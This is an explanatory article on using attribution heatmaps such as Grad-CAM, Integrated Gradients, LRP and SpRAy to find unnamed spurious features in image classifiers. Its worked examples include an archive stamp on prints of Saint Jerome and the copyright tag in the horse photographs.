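# Finding Spurious Features with Heatmaps in Artistic and Synthetic Images, without Naming Them First

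## What it means to locate an unnamed spurious feature

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each of a fixed set of labels, or classes, such as "cat" and "dog" or the names of saints. Developers collect correctly labelled pictures (the training data), and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal weights, often many millions of them, until the scores mostly agree with the labels. For each picture, the program computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the final scores. Most activations have no obvious meaning to a person, but some rise and fall with something recognisable, such as an edge, a texture or a face.

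Since training checks little besides agreement with the labels, the model can learn any feature of a picture that predicts the label, including objects, textures, colours and marks. A core feature is part of what makes the image a member of its class. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no legitimate link to the class. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a well-known case involving photographs of horses, some of which carried a copyright tag. Removing the tag from one of them stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made it label the car a horse.

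Failures like this are easy to miss. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same spurious feature, so accuracy stays high until someone runs the model on pictures without it.

A heatmap is a picture laid over the input image that shows how much each region contributed to the model's output, usually with warm colours for high scores. An attribution method computes the heatmap from a model and an input. There are many such methods, and they differ in how they divide the output among the pixels. Heatmaps appeal to people looking for spurious features because nobody has to say beforehand what to look for. If a corner of the image is highlighted, a person can check what is there.

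### Saint Jerome and the archive stamp

Suppose a museum wants a model that separates Saint Jerome from other saints, using 500 scanned prints of Jerome and 500 of the others. The museum hopes the model will use the familiar attributes engravers gave Jerome, such as a lion and a cardinal's hat. But most of the Jerome prints came from one archive, which stamps its sheets.

| | Stamp | No stamp | Total |
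|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Other saints | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A rule could ignore the saint and answer "Jerome" whenever there is a stamp. It would be right on 400 stamped Jeromes and 450 unstamped others, or 85% of the 1,000 prints. The stamp is a strong clue in this collection because 400 of the 450 stamped prints, or 89%, are Jeromes. On a balanced set of prints from a library that stamps nothing, the same rule would answer "not Jerome" every time and score 50%.

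These figures describe the collection, not a trained model. A classifier that scores 85% on these prints might have learned the stamp, or the lion and the hat, or some mixture. Its results on the 150 prints where stamp and saint disagree (the 100 unstamped Jeromes and the 50 stamped others) are better evidence of what it learned than its overall score, but nobody can pick out those prints without already knowing about the stamp.

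### Highlighting, reliance and spuriousness

Suppose the museum computes heatmaps for the "Jerome" score and they highlight the stamp. To conclude that the model has a spurious feature, the museum needs separate evidence for each of three claims: that the heatmaps highlight the stamp, that the model relies on the stamp, and that this reliance is spurious.

Whether a map highlights the stamp is a fact about the map, which anyone can check by looking or by measuring how much of the total score falls inside the stamp's outline. The answer also depends on the attribution method, because different methods can give completely different scores for the same model. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) starts from this problem. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that the field has no consensus on the intended purpose of these maps, and that "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" are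 different questions for a map to answer.

The model relies on the stamp if changing the stamp changes the output. An intervention tests this by deliberately changing the image or the activations, for example by painting the stamp out and running the model again. A map that highlights a feature the model does not rely on is a false alarm. False alarms are a reasonable concern because Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that, on photographs of cats and dogs, five attribution methods highlighted a watermark nearly as strongly when it had carried no information about the class in training as when it had.

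A model can also rely on a spurious feature to different degrees. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The researchers switched off the 20 internal filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The model's confidence declined, but the filters were not decisive, and the researchers inferred that the model had other evidence for the safe. Likewise, "the model relies on the stamp" could mean that the stamp determines the answer or only that it shifts the score slightly.

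Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines this formally, starting with someone designating a subset of the input features as relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any feature outside that subset is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The pixels alone don't determine which features belong in the subset. In the survey's running example, a classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds, and a water background is spurious. The same background would be relevant if the task were to classify birds by habitat.

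The survey also separates correlations by origin. Some arise in sampling. The survey's example is a dataset in which only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, which is essentially the same case as the Jerome stamp. Other correlations already exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, and Jerome appears in the wilderness more often than many saints do. Better data collection would remove the stamp's correlation but not the wilderness's, and art historians might reasonably disagree about whether a model should use a rocky landscape as evidence for Jerome.

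Researchers also differ on what counts as spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed how papers justify calling a correlation spurious and found few that used the statistical definition (a correlation that is not causal). Researchers instead judged correlations by whether they were relevant to the task, carried over to new data, would be used by a human, or did harm. In one case, which began with heatmaps, a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and the token's position differed between hospitals. All four criteria count against the token, and probably against the stamp, but they could conflict for the lion or the landscape.

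A model can rely on a feature even when there is no spurious correlation. If the archive had stamped half of the Jeromes and half of the others, the stamp would predict nothing. A good model might still use it, because knowing where the stamp's ink lies helps to discount that ink where it covers the saint's face. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and Clark and colleagues stress that the best possible model has to use suppressors when they are present. A confirmed change in output after removing the stamp would therefore not be enough to show that the stamp is a spurious feature.

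### Which pictures count as non-photorealistic

A non-photorealistic image is one that does not look like a photograph. These images vary widely, in ways that affect what a heatmap can show.

A computer renders a scene from a geometric description of objects, lights and a camera. Simple rendering produces flat surfaces and clean edges. Rendered scenes are convenient because whoever built the scene knows where every object is and can move a suspicious one.

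Artworks offer no such record. *Smelly, dense, and spreaded* (2025), which presents a dataset of objects in historical art, notes that artworks range from naturalistic paintings that resemble photographs to abstract works. It is uncertain how much this matters to a model. *VisualOverload* (2025), which tests models with questions about crowded paintings, argues that paintings differ from photographs in style and colour but keep the core features of objects, and it did not find that this difference explained the models' low scores. That result concerns answers to questions, and heatmaps could behave differently. Some properties of a painting, such as brushwork and emotional tone, are also hard to outline because they have no particular location. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues, 2026) lists both, alongside depicted objects,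 among the things a single description may mention.

Sketches remove most colour and texture and leave lines. Stylised AI-generated pictures can imitate any of these styles, but they have no painter and usually no scene file that records where each thing was meant to be. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak et al. (2026) observe that synthetic data for art classification has almost always consisted of flat, generated images like these. They instead place real catalogue images of paintings inside rendered three-dimensional rooms, creating a hybrid of real and synthetic imagery.

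"Synthetic" describes a picture's origin, so a synthetic picture can still be photorealistic, like a street scene from a good renderer or a photograph edited with an AI tool. Experiments on such pictures can be very informative because the experimenter controls what is in them, but applying their results to an engraving is an inference. Each Jerome scan is a photographic record of an engraving, so it also includes paper, margins and stamps that the engraver didn't draw.

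### What "without naming" excludes

Locating a feature without naming it (the technical term is "vocabulary-free") means finding it without a list of words, a text prompt or a labelled set of examples for that feature. The last condition rules out concept activation vectors, which measure a model's sensitivity to concepts that people have defined, typically by collecting example pictures of each one. A museum that collects fifty images of stamps for this purpose must already suspect that stamps are the spurious feature.

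Someone can name the feature after the heatmap locates it, for example by seeing a highlighted corner, recognising an archive stamp and writing "archive stamp" in the notes. They can also name the class beforehand, since a heatmap has to be made for some output, which here is "Saint Jerome". This needs care with models that match pictures to text, because the class can itself be the feature, and then somebody has to think of the feature before making the map. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) includes such maps of Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve* for the class "snake" and Monet's *Japanese Footbridge* for "bridge".

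By contrast, the BEE method from *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) names the features it finds. It runs a captioning model over the training images, extracts keywords, uses a language model to discard those that refer to the classes themselves, and ranks the rest by how closely they match what the classifier has learned for each class. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, BEE connected "firemen" with the class "fire truck". The researchers then generated 1,000 pictures from a prompt for a peafowl and another 1,000 from a prompt that added firemen. The classifier recognised a peafowl in all of the first set but in only 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck".

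Păduraru and colleagues argue that naming is necessary. They object to methods that only sort the data into easy and hard cases, because a repair stays opaque while nobody can say what was wrong. This seems a good reason to name the feature eventually, but a much weaker reason to start from a name, because BEE can rank only what appears in the captions. A caption for a Jerome print would plausibly include a man, a book and a lion, but probably not a small oval stamp near the margin.

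### Why a list of suspects is not enough

A list of suspected spurious features leaves out the ones nobody expected. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that some photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class bear watermarks in Chinese characters, and that a widely used classifier relied on them to predict "carton". Someone listing what might be confused with a cardboard box would probably not think of Chinese characters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes more generally that datasets with millions of samples may contain unnoticed artefacts that a model can exploit.

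A second reason is that text-prompted segmentation systems can misidentify objects, especially when an object is a likeness of something else. In these systems, a user types a short phrase and gets back a mask, a filled-in outline of every matching object. One could type "stamp", "lion" and "hat" and see which mask the heatmap overlaps, but the masks may cover the wrong objects.

*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the CAFE benchmark, which measures this. The benchmark was built from photographs in which an object's outline had already been recorded. One AI model wrote editing instructions and another carried them out, changing the object's surface pattern, surroundings or material while keeping its outline. An elephant might get zebra stripes, or a dog might become a crystal sculpture of a dog. Human reviewers cut 48,423 raw edits down to 2,146, keeping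 an image only if at least two of three experts found the edit reliable and valid. Each image comes with a correct prompt (such as "amethyst crystal") and a misleading one (such as "living dove"). A false positive occurs when a model returns a confident mask for the misleading prompt.

| System | Pattern changed (1,111 images) | Surroundings changed (593) | Material changed (442) |
|---|---|---|---|
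| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1% | 4.7% | 63.3% |
| OWLv2 + SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| SAM 3 with a GPT-5.5 agent | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% |

The last column bears on art because it contains the sculptures and other artificial likenesses. SAM 3, Meta's segmentation model, accepted the misleading prompt for about two thirds of them, and nearly all of those masks (65.6% of the cases) were on the edited object. In 37.8% of cases it also failed to find that object when given the correct prompt. The 99.3% for Grounded SAM 2 is less informative than it looks, because that system accepted almost every misleading prompt of any kind. Adding a language model that could call SAM 3 repeatedly and inspect the masks reduced the rate to 29.2%, which is much lower but still high.

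The misleading prompts in this group rely on qualifiers such as "living", "real" and "functional", so a system could fail on them simply because it mostly ignores adjectives. The images are AI-edited photographs, so extending the result to paintings and prints is an inference. For some purposes the error is useful, since a museum searching for "lion" wants to find the engraved lion, which a system that accepted only living animals would miss. The error is harmful when people treat the mask as proof of what a region contains.

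Evidence from real objects supports the same conclusion. In *ENEAS*, del Pino, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran SAM 3 with the prompt "person" on video frames of a church where visitors stood among lifelike statues. It found 83.7% of the people, but only 11.1% of its masks were of people. The researchers work for a company presenting a competing method, and they labelled the frames themselves, so the exact figure is less reliable than the overall finding.

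SAM 3 also makes the opposite error on actual paintings. Fanelli and colleagues took the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on WikiArt, had a model describe them, and gave SAM 3 the phrases from those descriptions. It returned nothing for 35% of the phrases for ordinary objects and for 46% of the 197 phrases that named a religious, mythological or historical figure. Some of these empty results may be correct, since the describing model sometimes invents things that aren't in the painting. Even so, a museum that typed "stamp" and got no mask could not conclude that the prints had no stamps. The model card in *SAM 3* (2025) recommends further training for niche domains.

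Segmenting without a prompt avoids the need for a vocabulary. However, *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) found that the automatic mode of SAM 2, the previous version, needed separate settings for each image to give good results on artworks.

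## How a heatmap is computed

Every attribution method below takes an image and one of the model's outputs, such as the score for "Saint Jerome", and produces a grid of numbers, which software colours to make the heatmap. In the formulas, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is one of its pixel values and $f_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$.

### Input gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest map is the input gradient,

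$$\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is the rate at which the class score changes when pixel value $x_i$ changes slightly. One run of the model and one backward sweep through it give this rate for every pixel at once, so the map is cheap and has the full resolution of the image. It is less good at separating classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reported that pixel-level gradient maps look nearly identical whichever class one asks about. Their example is a photograph of a cat and a dog, mapped with a cleaned-up variant called guided backpropagation.

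Gradients also fail when a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1 until $x = 1$, then stays there. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so it attributes none of the rise to $x$, even though $x$ caused all of it. The same could happen with an archive stamp. If half of its ink were enough to push the "Jerome" score to its maximum, slightly more or less ink in the full stamp would barely change the score, and the gradient there would be close to zero.

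Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, a reference image meant to contain no information, such as a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a credit of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is the whole change in $f$. The credits of all pixels always add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps and computes a gradient at each one. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this sum usually comes within 5% of the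 right total, and they advise checking that it does.

Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pure black pixel gets zero credit under a black baseline, regardless of its effect on the model's output. The ink of a black stamp on a print would therefore get no credit, and any credit would go to the paper around and between its lines. A white baseline would do the reverse. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal. For an engraving, a blank sheet seems at least as natural a baseline as a black rectangle, though this is an inference from the formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other baselines in use, including the average training image, random training images and a blurred copy of the input.

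Completeness doesn't settle how to divide the credit, either. Suppose the score is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which needs both features, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. A related method from the theory of cost-sharing, which averages over every order of adding the features, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. But an Integrated Gradients heatmap would leave $x_2$ blank, even though the score would be zero without it. The straight line from baseline to image is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness but may treat interchangeable pixels unequally.

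### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each layer has a set of channels. Each channel is a small grid of numbers that measure how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in the grid.

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer and then add up the averages with class-specific weights $w^c_k$. The score is the same if one swaps the order of the sums:

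$$f_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is the contribution of one position, and the grid of brackets is the heatmap. This decomposition is exact, apart from any constant term, but only for networks with that design. Other networks need to be rebuilt and retrained, which lowered the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used classifier, by about three percentage points on photographs.

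Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding by estimating the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the model and a partial backward pass. Its map has the same resolution as the layer it comes from, which is 14 × 14 cells for VGG-16, and software smoothly enlarges it to cover the image. For a 224 × 224 pixel input, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this coarseness is why their maps missed thin objects such as bicycles. A small stamp might fill a single cell, and the smooth enlargement would hide how little detail the map contains.

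We can compute a heatmap by hand for a network with two channels and a 2 × 2 grid. Let the channel maps be $[[0,2],[1,0]]$ and $[[1,0],[5,0]]$, with weights 0.5 and −0.2.

| Position | Channel 1 × 0.5 | Channel 2 × −0.2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

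After the ReLU, only the top-right cell is nonzero. The bottom-left cell now looks the same as the bottom-right one, which had no activation. Yet the bottom-left cell had the strongest activation in either channel, and it contained both evidence for the class (0.5) and stronger evidence against it (−1), neither of which is visible in the finished map. The ReLU also changes the sum of the cells from 0.3 to 1.

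Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients to see the hidden part. The weights become −0.5 and 0.2, the weighted sum becomes $[[0.2,-1],[0.5,0]]$, and the ReLU leaves $[[0.2,0],[0.5,0]]$. This second map highlights the regions whose removal should make the model more confident in the class.

The ReLU helps Grad-CAM locate the labelled object. On ImageNet photographs, leaving it out raised the error rate for drawing a box around that object from 59.65% to 74.98%. But that test measures how well a map locates the labelled object, whereas someone looking for spurious features wants to see everything that moved the score. For example, if a model treats a stamp as a sign of Jerome, a stamp on a print of another saint counts against "other saint". A Grad-CAM map for "other saint" could leave the stamp blank, though a map of the same print for "Jerome" could show it.

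### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the score itself and pass it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. The amounts passed back are called relevance, and the conservation rule of LRP requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

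$$f_c(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

The basic way to achieve this is to split each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and is connected to neuron $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The result has one value per pixel. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

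Conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that gives every pixel's score the same sign as the prediction. The scores add up to the right total, but for a positive prediction the map would contain no evidence against the class, which is rarely realistic. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several procedures can satisfy.

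The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. *EVO-LRP* (2025) sets out two common alternatives. The ε rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator. The αβ rule shares out relevance among the positive and negative contributions separately, multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by −β, and requires α − β = 1. The differences can be large. Take an invented neuron with a relevance of 2 and two inputs that contributed 3 and −2.9:

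| Rule | To the first input | To the second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | −58 | 2 |
| ε = 0.001 | 59.4 | −57.4 | 1.98 |
| ε = 1 | 5.5 | −5.3 | 0.2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used the table's smaller ε, 0.001, on rendered scenes, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the larger, 1, in the final layer of a classifier for tissue images. The ε rule loses relevance in the table, and *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) confirms that it is one of the few LRP rules that don't conserve the total. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 conserves the total but removes the evidence against the class, much as Grad-CAM does. A description of how an LRP map was made is therefore incomplete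 without the rule and its parameter values.

Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients are the same for both networks because they depend only on the function.

### Occlusion and ScoreCAM

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. One covers a patch $p$ of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls:

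$$O_c(p) = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

Repeating this across the image gives a map whose resolution depends on the patch's size and how far it moves each time. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels on a photograph and judged 35 × 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth. A patch smaller than the stamp might leave enough of it visible for the model to use, while a much larger one would also cover whatever is next to it. Each position requires a full run of the model, so a 14 × 14 grid takes 196 runs, plus one for the original image.

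Occlusion is the only method here that directly measures how the score changes when part of the picture is covered. However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score could fall simply because the covered picture is unlike anything in the training data.

ScoreCAM combines occlusion with the channel maps of CAM. It enlarges each channel's map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask, so that the image stays visible mainly where that channel was active. The heatmap is a weighted sum of the channel maps, as in Grad-CAM, but each channel's weight is based on the model's score for the masked image. ScoreCAM needs no gradients, but it takes one run of the model per channel, and the last convolutional layer often has hundreds of channels. The heatmap's detail is also still limited by the resolution of that layer.

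### LeGrad, a method for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. It usually adds another token to summarise the whole image. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from the others, and an attention map records how much each token took from each of the others. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) observed in *LeGrad* that attention maps used directly as heatmaps for photographs tend to highlight a few isolated spots, often in the background.

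LeGrad measures how sensitive the class score is to the attention. At each layer $l$ it averages the tokens and applies the classifier to the average, which gives a provisional score $s^l$. It then computes the gradient of $s^l$ with respect to that layer's attention map $A^l$, sets negative values to zero and averages over the layer's $h$ attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) and over the $n+1$ tokens that receive information. The last step is to average over all $L$ layers:

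$$E_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{h(n+1)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{ij}}\right)^{+}$$

Each patch $j$ has one value $E_j$. The software drops the summary token, arranges the patch values in a grid, enlarges the grid and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. The heatmap's resolution is that of the patches. On one standard transformer, LeGrad processed 96 images per second, compared with 108 for Grad-CAM and 4 for LRP.

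Because LeGrad discards negative gradients, it can also hide evidence against a class. The rescaling also sets the brightest patch to 1 even if no patch had much influence, so equally bright spots on two prints may not mean equal influence.

| Method | Access needed | Resolution | Cost per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients | Pixel | One run, one backward sweep |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, a baseline | Pixel | 20 to 300 gradients |
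| Grad-CAM | Gradients, one layer's channels | Layer grid | One run, part of a backward sweep |
| LRP | All weights and activations, a rule for each layer | Pixel | One run, one special backward sweep |
| Occlusion | Output only | Patch size and step | One run per position |
| ScoreCAM | Output, one layer's channels | Layer grid | One run per channel |
| LeGrad | Gradients, attention maps | Transformer patch | One run, backward sweeps through the layers |

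### Choices that change the map

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a heatmap should be published with the assumptions behind it. These include baselines and LRP rules, as well as choices that look more like program settings but can change the heatmap just as much.

The most basic choice in computing a heatmap is the target class. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering model for the colour of a fire hydrant in a photograph. The Grad-CAM map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. One can also compute a map for a class the model has rejected. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that an image classifier assigned more than 99.99% probability to "airliner" and almost none to "boxer" and "tiger cat". Grad-CAM still located both animals. They fairly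 present this as robustness, but it also means that a clear map for "Jerome" is no evidence that the model predicted "Jerome".

The heatmap also depends on whether the target is the raw class score or the final probability. The probability of "Jerome" rises when the score for Jerome rises or the score for another saint falls, so a heatmap of the probability mixes evidence for Jerome with evidence against the other saints.

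For methods that read a particular layer, the choice of layer is another setting. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became worse at locating objects in photographs when it used earlier layers. Bousselham and colleagues found that the best number of layers for LeGrad depended on the size of the model. They also compared three transformers with the same architecture, trained on different collections of pictures, and found that the last layer contributed most in two of them and the second-to-last in the third. A layer that works well for one model may therefore not work well for another.

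A heatmap that shows both positive and negative values needs a colour legend, because conventions differ. The tissue study uses red for evidence in favour of the class and blue for evidence against it. In the occlusion maps of Selvaraju and colleagues, blue marks regions where covering the image lowers the score, so blue is evidence in favour.

Finally, many maps are cut at a display threshold, which hides all values below it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when drawing boxes, while Bousselham and colleagues cut at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stamp with a value of 0.4 beside a face with a value of 1 would be visible at the first threshold but not at the second. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* calls fixed thresholds "notoriously sensitive" to the method, the dataset and the class, so it tries thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9 and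 reports the best result for each method. That is reasonable for comparing methods when the right answers are known, but a museum looking for an unknown feature has no right answers to guide its choice of threshold. That study and Selvaraju and colleagues both also keep only the largest connected region when they draw a box. If a map highlighted the saint's head and, separately, a small stamp in the margin, this step would remove the stamp.

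### Which maps need words

A heatmap for a classifier's own output doesn't require the user to supply any words, because the class names come with the model. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a model trained to tell doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search engine. The maps showed that the model relied on the face and hairstyle, although nobody had named either feature beforehand. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. Retraining with added pictures of male nurses and female doctors raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82% to 90%.

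CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. A heatmap for CLIP therefore needs a text prompt, and it shows which regions of the image affect the score for that prompt.

LeGrad can use the same method whether the classifier that turns tokens into scores was learned in training or built from the text of prompts. With a typed prompt, the search stays vocabulary-free only if the prompt doesn't name the feature. A map for "a print of Saint Jerome" could still reveal an unsuspected stamp, but someone who types "an archive stamp" already suspects one. Even a perfect map for the stamp prompt would only show where CLIP finds a stamp, not whether the museum's own classifier, which is a different model, uses it.

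### A place, not a property

All of these methods assign a number to each location in the image without identifying which property of that location the model used, such as its colour, shape or texture.

Each cell of a Grad-CAM map is a sum over channels, so the map doesn't preserve how much each channel contributed. In the worked example, the 1 in the top-right corner came from channel 1, but the map would be the same whether that channel responds to purple ink or to oval outlines. Pixel-level methods produce sharper maps but have the same limitation. The relevance that LRP assigns to a pixel is a total over everything the network computed from it, and the usual display of Integrated Gradients merges each pixel's red, green and blue values into one.

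*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* illustrates the problem with a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts was decisive. In another example, the maps highlight the eye region in three portraits that a model assigned to different age groups. A further analysis of the model's internal channels suggested large irises for the child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult and wrinkles for the oldest person. The maps alone could not have distinguished these features. Similarly, the doctor and nurse maps highlighted the head, but it took a count of the training pictures to connect this with gender.

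The heatmap could be the same whether the model uses the stamp's colour, its oval outline or its lettering, but the repair the museum needs could depend on which one it uses. Converting all the scans to greyscale might solve the problem if the model uses the colour, but would change little if it uses the outline or lettering.

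## Finding recurring features across many images without a word list

A heatmap describes one picture, so it can't show whether the model uses the same feature in others. If the museum's first map highlights a stain in the margin, the stain might be on one sheet or on two hundred. Someone who checks only a sample of the maps can also miss a feature. The copyright tag in the horse photographs appeared on about a fifth of them, so someone inspecting ten random horse maps would have had an 11% chance of seeing no tag. For a mark on 2% of the pictures, the chance of missing it in 50 random maps would be 36%.

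Looking at more heatmaps helps, but people still overlook patterns. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* reports that people who inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of a photograph collection missed a spurious feature that software later found by grouping the heatmaps.

Software can turn many pictures into a short list of candidate features by grouping similar heatmaps or by splitting the model's activations into components that recur across pictures. Neither method needs a word list, but a person still has to look at the candidates and work out what they are.

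### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* introduced, groups heatmaps by similarity. The software computes an LRP map for every picture of interest, usually one class at a time, and shrinks the maps to a common small size. It then measures the similarity of each pair. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

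$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls. The software can keep only the links between each map and its $k$ nearest neighbours. This produces a graph in which each map is a point and each link has a weight.

Let $S$ be the table of link weights and $D$ a diagonal table holding each map's total weight. The software computes

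$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

and takes the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each map a short list of coordinates in which strongly linked maps lie close together, and an ordinary clustering algorithm can then divide them into groups.

Suppose four prints of Jerome have maps with only two cells, one for the stamped corner and one for the lion, and the maps are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1). With $\sigma = 0.5$, the first two maps have a similarity of 0.96, and the first and last have a similarity of 0.02. If each map keeps only the link to its nearest neighbour, the graph splits into two separate pairs and the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each separate group. Groups in real data usually overlap a little, so the software looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an eigengap.

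Finally, a person looks at some maps from each group. SpRAy compares the maps, not the pictures, so two prints that look alike can end up in different groups if one map highlights the stamp and the other highlights the lion.

### The horse photographs

The horse case came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers compared a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both models classified horses well. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector model's heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the source of the picture.

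This model's answer changed when the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph or pasted it onto a picture of a car. Cutting out the tag barely changed the neural network's decision. This control makes it unlikely that the first model's answer changed simply because the cut had damaged the photograph.

According to a figure caption in the paper, the Fisher vector model could no longer recognise the horse after the tag was removed, while the main text describes a significantly weaker decision. Both accounts support the conclusion that the model relied on the tag, but only the caption implies that the tag determined the model's answer.

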